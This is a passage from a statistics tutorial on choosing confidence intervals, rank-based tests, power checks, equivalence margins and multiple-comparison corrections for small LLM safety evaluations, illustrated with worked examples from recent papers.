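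These figures apply only to the samples that passed the normality test. Most exponential samples of this size fail it and go to the Mann–Whitney test, so the procedure as a whole gave 4.8% false positives. Across all the cases that Rochon and colleagues simulated, the overall rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.6%. They conclude that testing for normality first is formally incorrect and unnecessary, though it did little harm in these cases. If a t-test seems doubtful, they recommend using a rank-based test regardless of any pre-test.

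Taraghi and colleagues ran this pre-test before each analysis but ended up using rank-based tests throughout, so they avoided the problem of switching between tests. They could have chosen rank-based tests before collecting data, because they already knew the scores had a ceiling and the base models differed greatly.

### Intervals on small benchmarks

The distribution of scores also matters when choosing a confidence interval for a single score. A common method, which Anthropic recommends, is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, so it works best for large benchmarks.

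Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the central limit theorem (CLT) works on small evals. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true rate. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals had a coverage of 92.5%, so they missed the true rate 1.5 times as often as they should. With fewer questions, coverage was even lower.

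Some of these failures are obvious without a simulation. If a model responds safely to all 30 prompts in a category, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 29 safe responses, it runs from 90.2% to 103.1%. The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate *p* for which the observed rate $\hat{p}$ is within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from *p* instead of from the observed rate:

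$$|\hat{p}-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 30 safe responses out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100%, and for 29 out of 30 it runs from 83.3% to 99.4%. The choice of interval matters much less on the full HEx-PHI benchmark, where the ends of the two intervals differ by about half a percentage point for 300 safe responses out of 330.

A Bayesian interval also works. The analyst first treats all true rates as equally likely, then updates on the data. After *s* safe responses out of *n*, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 30 safe responses out of 30, the interval runs from 88.8% to 99.9%.

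The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, did about as badly as the normal approximation. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. If all 30 responses are safe, every new sample contains only safe responses, so the interval again has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues found similar problems in comparisons of two models and in clustered data, where even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. They recommend Bayesian methods for these cases. Their main simulations favour those methods because the true rates were drawn from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. They give no exact number of questions above which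 the normal approximation becomes safe, because this depends on the data. For example, a true rate of 99% needs far more questions than one of 50%.

### Matched scores: the signed-rank and sign-flip tests

The signed-rank test uses the order of the differences by size, along with their signs. For the eight changes above, the steps are:

1. Sort the changes by size, ignoring their signs, and rank them from 1 for the smallest to 8 for the largest.

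| Change | +1 | +2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

2. Add up the ranks of the positive changes: 1 + 2 = 3. The negative ranks add up to 33.
3. Count how many patterns of signs would give a result at least this one-sided. Under the null hypothesis, each change is equally likely to be positive or negative, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns. In five of them, the positive ranks sum to 3 or less: no positive ranks, only rank 1, only rank 2, only rank 3, or ranks 1 and 2 together.
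4. Double this to include equally extreme results in the other direction. The exact two-sided p-value is 10/256 = 0.039.

The rank-based test's p-value of 0.039 is slightly higher than the t-test's 0.030. But if the −12 had been −40, it would still have had rank 8, and the rank-based p-value would have been the same.

The standard Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives changes of the same size the average of their ranks and drops changes of exactly zero. Dropping zeros can discard a lot of data when scores are coarse. If safety stayed the same in 12 settings and fell in 6, the test uses only the 6, so an evaluator should also report that 12 settings did not change.

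The null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that the differences are symmetric around zero. If they are symmetric around some other value, their mean and median are equal, and a significant result means that both differ from zero. This interpretation fails when the differences are skewed. Suppose safety rises by two points in 80 settings and falls by eight in the other 20. The mean change is zero, but the signed-rank test gives p ≈ 0.01 in favour of an improvement. The test is based on the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, which Arawjo uses to build a version that corrects for judge bias. With skewed data, this median can differ from both the mean and the median of the differences themselves.

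The symmetry assumption is often reasonable when a study compares two methods in matched settings. If the methods are interchangeable, swapping their labels reverses the sign of every difference, so the differences must be symmetric around zero. Changes from a fixed base score need not be symmetric, especially near a ceiling. The example study's comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable than its tests against the base models. Its average decline of 2.58 points was not significant, but the signed-rank test does not test the mean directly. A few large losses can lower the mean while barely affecting the ranks.

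The *sign-flip permutation test* uses the actual differences instead of their ranks. The analyst calculates the mean under every possible pattern of signs and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. For the eight changes, this happens in 10 of 256 patterns, so p is again 0.039. The two tests agree here because the same ten patterns are the most extreme for both, which is not always the case. Twenty differences have more than a million patterns, so with larger samples the analyst usually tries a few thousand at random. The null hypothesis is still symmetry around zero, but the test is designed to detect a shift in the mean.

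The sign test is simpler and counts only how many scores rose and how many fell. It does not assume that the changes are symmetrically distributed, but it ignores their size, so a one-point drop in safety counts the same as a 40-point drop. Six declines out of eight changes give a two-sided p-value of 0.29.

### Independent groups: the Mann–Whitney test

Some data have no natural pairs. If an evaluator trains five models with method A and five with method B, all from the same base model with different random seeds, no A run corresponds to a particular B run. Suppose the A runs score 90, 92, 94, 95 and 97, and the B runs score 71, 80, 85, 88 and 93.

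The Mann–Whitney test compares every A run with every B run, which gives 25 pairs. The statistic *U* is the number of pairs in which the A run has the higher score, here 23. (A tie would count as half.) If the two methods had the same distribution of scores, every set of five scores out of the ten would be equally likely to belong to A. There are 252 such sets, and eight of them give a split at least as uneven as 23–2, in either direction, so p = 8/252 = 0.032. Dividing *U* by the number of pairs gives a useful effect size, an estimated 92% probability that a random A run scores higher than a random B run.

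The Mann-Whitney test can find a significant difference between two methods with the same median score, so in general it is not a test of medians, though people often describe it as one. Suppose method A is equally likely to score 80, 90 or 91, and method B is equally likely to score 89, 90 or 99. Both have a median of 90, but B scores higher than A 61% of the time if ties count as half. With enough runs, the test will almost certainly find a significant difference. It tests medians only if the two distributions have the same shape and one is shifted along the scale, and in that case it equally tests means. Safety scores often don't meet this condition. In the example study, changes under P-Tuning had a standard deviation more than three times that of changes under IA³.

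### Three or more conditions: the Friedman test

Taraghi and colleagues used the Friedman test to compare four methods across the same settings. The test ranks the methods within each setting, so differences between easy and difficult base models do not affect the comparison. The table below shows made-up ranks for five settings, with the safest method in each ranked 4.

| Setting | IA³ | LoRA | Prompt-Tuning | P-Tuning |
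|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 19 | 15 | 10 | 6 |

If the methods were interchangeable, each sum would be 12.5 on average. The test statistic measures how far the sums $R_j$ are from this value, for *n* settings and *k* methods:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_j R_j^2-3n(k+1)$$

The statistic is 11.64, and the usual chi-squared approximation gives p ≈ 0.009. Dividing the statistic by *n*(*k* − 1) gives Kendall's *W*, an effect size that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the methods have the same order in every setting. Here *W* is 0.78.

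A significant result means that at least one method tends to rank higher or lower than another. Identifying which pairs differ requires follow-up tests with a correction for multiple comparisons. Because the test uses only ranks within a setting, a gap of 0.3 points counts as much as one of 30.

The standard Friedman test also requires a score for every method in each setting. In the example study, at most three Prompt-Tuning runs on Llama remained after exclusions, so the test could compare all four methods in at most three of Llama's six settings.

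For three or more independent groups, the corresponding rank-based test is the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and compares the groups' average ranks.

### Yes-or-no outcomes: McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the usual choice for comparing two finished models on the same prompts. Its exact version is the coin-toss test described earlier, applied to the prompts on which the models' results differ.

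The exact test tends to give p-values that are too high when there are few disagreements, because only a few splits are possible. The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split. When A alone is safe on nine prompts and B alone on one, this lowers the p-value from 0.021 to 0.012. For an 8–2 split, the p-value falls from 0.11 to 0.065. The mid-p version does not guarantee that the false positive rate stays below 5%, but in practice it usually does.

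McNemar's test checks whether two judges' disagreements go more often in one direction than the other, not how often they disagree. Taraghi and colleagues used it to compare their two judges, which disagreed on 14% of the responses from Prompt-Tuning models. The disagreements went almost equally in both directions, so the result was not significant (p = 0.64). The judges disagreed on only 10% of IA³ responses, but GPT-4.1 was usually the stricter one, and this imbalance was significant. These tests pooled responses to the same prompts from three training runs, so their p-values overstate the evidence.

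If two models get different prompts, their results are not paired, and *Fisher's exact test* can compare the two rates. Bowyer and colleagues note that the test is conservative for small samples.

### When the mean is what matters

Suppose nine out of ten training runs with method A score 92 and the tenth scores 40, while method B always scores 90. A beats B 90% of the time, so with enough runs a Mann–Whitney test will favour A. But A's mean is 86.8. If the developer deploys a randomly chosen run, A will produce about 13 unsafe responses per 100 harmful requests on average, and B will produce 10.

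The mean is the right quantity when total harm matters, as it often does in safety evaluations, because the expected number of unsafe responses depends directly on it. Medians and ranks are more useful when the goal is to describe a typical run or when the score has no meaningful units. With ratings from 1 to 5, for example, the step from 1 to 2 may be less serious than the step from 4 to 5.

To compare means in matched data, an evaluator can use a paired t-test or a sign-flip test. For independent groups, Welch's t-test allows the two groups to have different spreads. With any of these tests, a small sample can still miss rare failures. If one run in ten collapses, three runs will all look fine 73% of the time. A developer who can discard broken runs before release may care less about the mean over all runs, but should then report how many runs failed and compare the ones that would be released.

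### What simulations of small evaluations found

Arawjo also ran simulations to find which intervals and tests work best on evaluations with fewer than 100 items, in order to choose the defaults for the evalstats package. The simulations covered pass/fail results, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. They used both synthetic data, including pass rates as extreme as 2% and 98%, and small random samples from real benchmark results. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on the synthetic pass/fail data.

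| Estimate | Interval | 15 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass rate | Normal approximation | 69.1% | 91.3% |
| One pass rate | Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| One pass rate | Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Difference on the same items | Bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% |
| Difference on the same items | Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 96.7% |

The Bonett–Price interval adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements and two to the number of items, then uses the normal approximation. For 100 prompts with nine disagreements in one direction and one in the other, it runs from about 1 to 14 percentage points. It is wider than necessary for very small samples, but its coverage never fell below 91.7% in any scenario. Arawjo prefers it to the Bayesian paired interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, whose coverage fell as low as 89.0% and which took much longer to compute.

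Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The intervals did better on samples from real benchmarks, with 85.5% coverage for a single pass rate at 15 items and 95.3% at 100. They perform worst when the pass rate is near 0 or 100%. At a true rate of 98%, a sample of 15 items contains no failures 74% of the time, and the bootstrap interval then has zero width. Good models often have safety scores in this range, so the warning matters more for safety evaluations than for most others. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, had adequate coverage for continuous scores and ratings, but Arawjo considers it too conservative to be a good default.

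For continuous scores, Arawjo recommends a *logit-t interval*, which is a t-interval calculated on a scale that stretches values near the bounds. Its coverage for a single mean was 95.4% at 15 items, compared with 87.9% for an ordinary t-interval. For the mean difference between two models on the same items, the ordinary t-interval already had 94.9% coverage, probably because much of the skew cancels in the differences.

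The choice of test made less difference. On synthetic continuous scores with 20 to 100 items, the signed-rank test and the sign-flip permutation test each gave 4.8% false positives, and the paired t-test gave 4.9%. All three detected about 54% of real differences, with rates within half a percentage point of one another. On real continuous data, the signed-rank test detected 70% and the t-test 73%. Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test because it is well known and slightly more conservative in small samples. For pass/fail data, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test, partly because its results usually agree with the Bonett–Price interval.

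These results apply to comparisons of two models on the same items. In the simulations without a true difference, the two models were interchangeable, which guaranteed the symmetry that the signed-rank test assumes. These simulations therefore don't show how well the test works when changes from a fixed base score are skewed. The evalstats package also reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so its results don't justify using any of these tests on three training runs.

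### Which test to use

| Data | Design | Test | A significant result suggests that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | Two models, same prompts | McNemar's, mid-p version | One model has a higher rate of safe responses |
| Safe or unsafe | Two models, different prompts | Fisher's exact | One model has a higher rate of safe responses |
| Scores or ratings | Two conditions, matched | Signed-rank | The differences are not symmetric around zero |
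| Scores, where the mean matters | Two conditions, matched | Sign-flip or paired t-test | The mean difference is not zero |
| Scores or ratings | Two independent groups | Mann–Whitney | One group tends to score higher |
| Scores, where the mean matters | Two independent groups | Welch's t-test | The means differ |
| Scores or ratings | Three or more conditions, matched | Friedman | At least one condition tends to rank differently |
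| Scores or ratings | Three or more independent groups | Kruskal–Wallis | At least one group tends to score differently |

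## Checking whether the test could have found a difference

Taraghi and colleagues warn that their rank-based tests have less power, so they are more likely to miss a real difference. People often say this about rank-based tests. With a few dozen observations, the loss of power is small, and on some data a rank-based test even detects more than the t-test. But with only three to five observations, a rank-based test can be unable to detect any difference, however large.

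### How much power rank-based tests lose

If a signed-rank test needs 105 pairs to have the same power as a t-test with 100, its relative efficiency is 100/105, or about 0.95. The *asymptotic relative efficiency*, which Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013), in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"*, trace back to lecture notes from 1948, is the limit of this ratio as the samples grow and the difference to be detected shrinks. For both the signed-rank and the Mann–Whitney test, compared with the t-test, it is

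$$ARE=12\,\sigma^2\left(\int f(x)^2\,dx\right)^2$$

where *f* is the density of the observations (or of the differences, for paired data) and σ² is its variance. The integral is large when many observations lie close together, because a small shift then changes many ranks. The variance is large when there are outliers, which inflate the t-test's standard error but barely affect the ranks.

| Distribution | Efficiency of the rank-based test |
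|---|---|
| Arch of a parabola (the worst case) | 0.864 |
| Normal | 0.955 |
| Uniform | 1.00 |
| Normal, but one observation in ten has three times the standard deviation | 1.37 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 1.50 |

For normal data the formula gives 3/π, or about 0.955. *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests* (Mood, 1954) derives the same value for two independent groups. So even with normal data, which suit the t-test best, a rank-based test loses only about one observation in 22 compared with the t-test.

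Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the efficiency never falls below 0.864. At worst, a rank-based test wastes 13.6% of the observations, while its possible advantage has no upper limit. According to Hallin and colleagues, this surprised statisticians at the time, many of whom had assumed that rank-based methods were convenient but inefficient.

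The fourth row of the table is probably closest to the example study, which pools changes from base models with very different spreads. At an efficiency of 1.37, a t-test needs 137 observations to match a rank-based test with 100. The proof does not strictly cover safety scores because it assumes continuous data and two groups that differ only by a shift (or, for paired data, a symmetric distribution). Safety scores have ties and a ceiling, and a fine-tuning method can change their spread. Still, the signed-rank test and the t-test also had almost the same power in Arawjo's simulations, which used 20 to 100 items.

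None of this helps with tiny samples. Suppose an evaluator has five matched pairs, the differences are normally distributed, and the true mean difference is twice their standard deviation, a huge effect. A paired t-test reaches significance about 90% of the time, but an exact signed-rank test never does.

### The smallest attainable p-value

An exact test gets its p-value by counting arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than the share of arrangements that are as one-sided as possible. With *n* pairs, there are 2ⁿ patterns of plus and minus signs. Only two of them are completely one-sided, all plus and all minus, so the smallest attainable two-sided p-value is

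$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{2^n}$$

The sign-flip test has the same minimum. For the Mann–Whitney test with *n* runs in each group, the arrangements are the ways of choosing which *n* of the 2*n* scores belong to method A, and two of them separate the groups completely:

$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

| *n* | Signed-rank, *n* pairs | Mann–Whitney, *n* against *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
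| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |

With three training runs per method, these tests therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference is. If method A scores 96, 95 and 94 and method B scores 41, 38 and 30, the Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.10, the same as for 92, 91 and 90 against 89, 88 and 87. Pairing the runs by random seed raises the minimum p-value to 0.25. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* offers the rule of thumb that the Mann–Whitney test always gives a p-value above 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total. Adding two runs to one group is enough to get below 0.05, because the minimum for three runs against five is 0.036.

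If the evaluator also has runs from a second base model, a permutation test can combine both sets, though the result applies only to those two base models. The test shuffles the labels A and B only within each base model. With three A runs and three B runs per base model, there are 20 × 20 = 400 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.005.

A test whose lowest possible p-value is just below 0.05 isn't much better than one whose lowest is just above it. With six pairs, the two lowest possible p-values are 0.031 and 0.0625, so the result is significant only if all six differences have the same sign. If each pair has a 90% chance of favouring the safer method, all six will have the same sign 53% of the time.

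Unchanged scores raise the minimum p-value further. SciPy, a widely used Python library, discards zero differences by default in its signed-rank test. If four of eight settings did not change, only four differences remain and the minimum is 0.125. The same minimum applies to exact McNemar tests, where *n* is the number of prompts on which the two models disagree, so they need at least six disagreements to reach p < 0.05.

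Software can also report a p-value below the smallest one the exact test can give. SciPy's signed-rank test goes through all the permutations when a small sample has ties, but its default Mann–Whitney test switches to a normal approximation if any scores are tied. Ties are common in a category of 30 prompts. If method A scores 93.3 in all three runs and method B scores 90.0 in all three, the approximation gives p = 0.047, although the exact p-value is 0.10. An evaluator who sees a significant result from three runs against three should check which method the software used.

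Some researchers calculate the lowest p-value their test can produce before they interpret any results. *Effects of spaced k-mers on alignment-free genotyping*, a genetics paper with nine pairs and 24 tests, gives 0.096 as the lowest possible p-value after a Bonferroni correction. It reports uncorrected p-values instead and warns readers that it does so.

*A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction* also notes that its five pairs could not give a p-value below 0.0625. But it then takes the lack of significance to confirm that the differences between its models are within the range of sampling variability. The test can't confirm this, because it could not have given a significant result.

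### Four base models in the example study

One of the robustness checks by Taraghi and colleagues has the same problem. To test whether IA³ behaves differently when it rescales a different part of the model's attention layers, they trained both versions on all four base models and averaged three runs for each. This left four pairs for each signed-rank test.

| Measure | Average change, original version | Average change, alternative version | p-value |
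|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (points) | +0.983 | +0.909 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy without enough context | 0.000 | −0.085 | 0.125 |
| Accuracy with context | 0.000 | −0.012 | 0.625 |
| Bias without enough context | 0.000 | +0.016 | 0.375 |
| Bias with context | 0.000 | +0.003 | 0.375 |

None of these tests could have reached a p-value of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value with four pairs is 0.125. The paper doesn't mention this. One test, for accuracy without enough context, did reach 0.125, so all four base models must have moved in the same direction. The average difference was 8.5 percentage points, but the result still counts as non-significant.

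The follow-up tests on LoRA's size and the number of virtual tokens were even less likely to find a difference. For each of three methods, Taraghi and colleagues used Friedman tests to compare three values of the relevant setting on five measures. Two of the 15 tests were significant, but the pairwise follow-ups found no significant differences. With four base models, the smallest possible p-value in these follow-ups is 0.375 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by three because there are three pairs.

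In one of the two cases, Prompt-Tuning's accuracy on questions with context, Kendall's *W* was 1.000, so the three lengths had the same ranking in all four base models. The averages suggest that each model lost more accuracy as the length increased from 20 to 50 to 100 tokens. The Friedman test could detect this pattern, since four identical rankings of three conditions have an exact p-value of 0.005, but the follow-up tests could not have detected it.

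The appendix calls the IA³ comparison descriptive and says that the analysis doesn't show hyperparameters to be irrelevant. The paper's discussion goes further, saying that the limited evidence from these paired tests reinforces the view that method family and base model matter most. The pairwise tests can't support that view, because they would have been non-significant whether or not the settings mattered.

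The study's main comparisons don't have this problem, because even 12 matched settings allow a p-value as low as 0.0005. The reported effect size for Gemma's decline in safety, 1.0424, suggests that safety fell in all 16 Gemma settings, since 16 changes in the same direction would produce that value if the effect size is the usual *z*/√*n*.

### Many attempts, few tasks

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models write more secure code if they see security tests. The models either saw the tests before writing a program or got the failures back afterwards and could revise it. A program counted as a success if it passed separate, hidden tests for function and security. The study has 2,705 attempts but only 31 tasks, nine from one benchmark and 11 from each of two others.

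Liang and colleagues used the task as the unit of analysis, averaging the five repetitions of each one. They then ran exact sign-flip tests with a Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.125, although some effects were large. For example, Qwen3-32B's success rate on the nine-task benchmark rose from 22.2% to 73.3% when the benchmark's tests were visible from the start.

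With nine tasks, the uncorrected p-value can be as low as 0.004, and with 11 it can be as low as 0.001, so the number of tasks alone did not rule out significance. But tasks with no change do not help lower the p-value, because reversing the sign of zero has no effect. On one of the 11-task benchmarks, structured feedback (a selected summary of the failures) changed three of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 55 attempts from failure to success and none from success to failure. At most three tasks can have changed, so the smallest possible p-value was at least 0.25. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the same benchmark, only one attempt changed, so the p-value had to be 1.

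The correction probably explains much of the rest. For example, if seven tasks all improve, the uncorrected p-value is 0.016, but correcting for eight tests raises it to 0.125.

Across all benchmarks and models, structured feedback repaired 80 programs and broke none that had passed. Liang and colleagues would have reported a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴ if they had treated these attempts as independent, but that would have been a mistake because many of the repairs involve the same few tasks. The corrected p-values do not show that feedback does nothing, since it did repair 80 programs. It remains uncertain how often feedback would help on other tasks, so Liang and colleagues emphasise the size of the effects and avoid claims of general superiority.

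### Why a non-significant result does not show that safety is unchanged

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model in eight matched settings, and the safety score changes by −1 point on average with a standard error of 2. The t-statistic is −0.5 and p is 0.63, so the developer reports that fine-tuning had no significant effect on safety. With eight pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.365 standard errors each way, from −5.7 to +3.7, so the data are compatible with either a five-point loss or a three-point gain.

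The evaluation was unlikely to detect a loss of that size. With this standard error, the true change would have to be about 6.5 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. An evaluator should calculate power using a difference that would matter in practice, not the observed difference. Power at the observed difference depends only on the p-value and the sample size, so it adds no information and is always low when the result is not significant.

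If the standard error had been 0.6, the same average change would still have been non-significant (p = 0.14), but the interval would have run from −2.4 to +0.4, which excludes a five-point loss. Both results could be described as "no significant difference", but the intervals show which one rules out a loss of that size.

The same problem affects the comparison between models fine-tuned on programming and matched models fine-tuned on conversation. Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety and concluded that the task "matters little". There are at most 32 matched pairs. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of ten points, which is plausible given the spreads elsewhere in the study, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference would extend 3.6 points each way. The conclusion may be right, but supporting it would require a confidence interval.

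With McNemar's test, a small number of disagreements can be good evidence of similarity, even though it makes a significant result impossible. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examines a technique that speeds up text generation by having a small model draft text that a larger one checks. For a looser version of the check, the study compared safety with and without the speed-up on three pairs of models, and the exact p-values were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625. A p-value of 0.5 means that there were only two disagreements, both in the same direction, and 0.625 means that four disagreements split three to one, so neither test had enough disagreements to reach significance.

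If two models disagree on four prompts out of 1,000, their scores on the full set can't differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. The evidence that safety is unchanged comes from how rarely the models disagree, not from the high p-value.

### When a missed loss costs more than a false alarm

Researchers often plan for 80% power, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a real effect, four times the usual 5% limit on false positives. This makes sense when the main risk is publishing false discoveries. In a safety check, a false positive typically leads to more testing and a delay, which is usually less serious than missing the damage and releasing a damaged model.

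The coin-toss example from the start shows the trade-off. The evaluator has ten prompts on which the old and new models disagree, and raises an alarm if the old model is the safe one on at least nine. Suppose 100 new models go through this check. Ten are worse, enough that the old model is the safe one in 80% of disagreements, and the other 90 are unchanged. On average, the evaluator misses about six of the ten worse models and raises one false alarm. If eight disagreements out of ten are enough for an alarm, the evaluator misses about three and raises five false alarms.

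The looser rule is better if avoiding three missed losses is worth four extra false alarms. It almost certainly is when the model gives instructions for serious crimes, but it may not be for a slight increase in rude replies. False alarms can also harm safety, since a developer who gets many may start to ignore them, or may respond with extra training that makes the model refuse harmless requests. A sensible compromise is to use the looser rule as a screen and collect more data whenever it raises an alarm.

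### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Loosening the threshold still leaves the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. A *non-inferiority test* reverses it. The evaluator chooses a margin δ, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true loss is at least that large. Only evidence against this hypothesis counts as evidence that the model is safe enough. With a mean change $\bar{d}$ and standard error *SE*, the test statistic is

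$$t=\frac{\bar{d}+\delta}{SE}$$

For the eight settings above, a margin of three points gives *t* = (−1 + 3)/2 = 1.0 and a one-sided p-value of 0.18, so the developer has not shown that the loss is smaller than three points. The ordinary test found "no significant effect" in the same data, so the two tests would lead to opposite default decisions.

An equivalence test also rules out a large gain. This matters when the evaluator wants to know whether two versions are interchangeable, such as two ways of running the same model. The usual procedure is *two one-sided tests* (TOST), one against a loss of δ and one against a gain of δ, and the evaluator reports the larger p-value. At a level of 0.05, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −4.8 to +2.8, which is not entirely within ±3.

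The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% significance level. Some evaluators prefer 2.5%, which corresponds to a 95% interval. With a margin of five points, the example passes the non-inferiority test at the 5% level (p = 0.043) but fails at 2.5%.

In a rank-based non-inferiority test, the evaluator adds δ to every difference and runs a one-sided signed-rank test. With n pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2ⁿ, so four pairs can't give a value below 0.0625 and can't establish non-inferiority at the 0.05 level, even if safety improved in all four. Small samples therefore make it harder for the developer to show that safety was maintained, which is appropriate for a safety claim.

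*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied equivalence tests to safety scores. The study compared the scores of six leading models with and without *scaffolds*, software that structures how a model works through a task, over 60,112 scored evaluations. Gringras registered a margin of ±2 percentage points before collecting the data. With ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, safety fell by 0.8 points on average. The drop was statistically significant but also passed the equivalence test, so it was probably real but too small to matter by the study's own standard.

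A separate comparison in the same study had the opposite outcome. Changing factual questions from multiple choice to open-ended lowered scores by 1.0 point. This difference was not significant, but Gringras did not establish equivalence either. The two estimates are almost the same size, so looking only at significance would give the wrong contrast between them.

Scores can be equivalent on average even when individual models' scores change a lot. A third scaffold, which splits a task into parts and merges the answers, made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Llama 4 score 18.8 points higher. The average change for these two models is an increase of one point.

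### Choosing a margin

The right margin depends on what the score is for, so no formula can give it. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses ±10 points, the same tolerance it used to set its difficulty levels. Four models' scores on matched puzzles differed significantly between the two languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, so the scores counted as equivalent. That margin seems reasonable for puzzles, but on harmful requests it would allow ten more unsafe responses per 100.

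Translating the margin into unsafe responses shows how strict it is. For a model that already responds safely 99% of the time, a two-percentage-point loss triples the number of unsafe responses, so a margin that looks strict for Mistral would be far too generous for that model. Developers of such models may want to define the margin as a ratio or set separate margins for the most dangerous categories.

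The evaluator must also fix the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick one that the data happen to satisfy. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of tool-using models, reports that all five of its comparisons fall within ±7 points. The paper discloses that a reviewer suggested this margin after the main results were known, labels the analysis exploratory, and notes that nobody had established seven points as negligible. This disclosure is honest, but it gives readers little reason to accept the margin.

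*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would succeed instead of choosing a margin. This is the size of the estimated effect plus the critical value times the standard error. For the eight settings above, it is 1 + 1.895 × 2 = 4.8 points, and readers can decide whether a loss of up to 4.8 points is acceptable. This is probably the best option for a published evaluation with many kinds of reader, but a developer deciding on a release still needs a limit set in advance.

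A strict margin requires a lot of data. In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The developer would need about 50 matched settings, instead of eight, to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within two points when safety has not changed.

Even a good margin leaves two problems. If each new version only has to be within two points of the previous one, ten versions could lose 20 points in total without failing a test, so each version should be compared with a fixed reference model. Measurement error is also more dangerous in an equivalence test than in an ordinary test. If a judge mislabels a random 10% of responses in both directions, a true loss of five points shrinks to four on average, and with enough prompts such errors can make a damaged model pass as equivalent.

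## Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing *k* models in pairs takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 tests, so four models need six tests and nine models need 36. Suppose none of the models really differ. If *m* tests at the 0.05 level are independent, each avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-0.95^m$$

If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 26% for six tests and 84% for 36. Pairwise comparisons are not independent, because A against B and A against C both use A's scores. If the scores are normally distributed and equally precise, an evaluator who compares every pair of identical models has a 20% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference with four models (six tests) and a 57% chance with nine (36 tests).

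A correction makes each test stricter to keep an error rate below a chosen limit across a *family* of tests. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Controlling either rate does not fix p-values that are too low for another reason, such as the pooled repeats in *Mind the GAP*.

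### The standard procedures

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/*m*, where α is the significance level for the family. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most *m* × α/*m* = α. This bound holds regardless of how the tests are correlated or how many null hypotheses are true. Equivalently, the analyst can multiply each p-value by *m* (capping the result at 1) and compare this *adjusted p-value* with α.

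Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee, also under any dependence, but is less strict:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and in general the *k*-th with α/(*m* − *k* + 1).
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all later ones are not significant.

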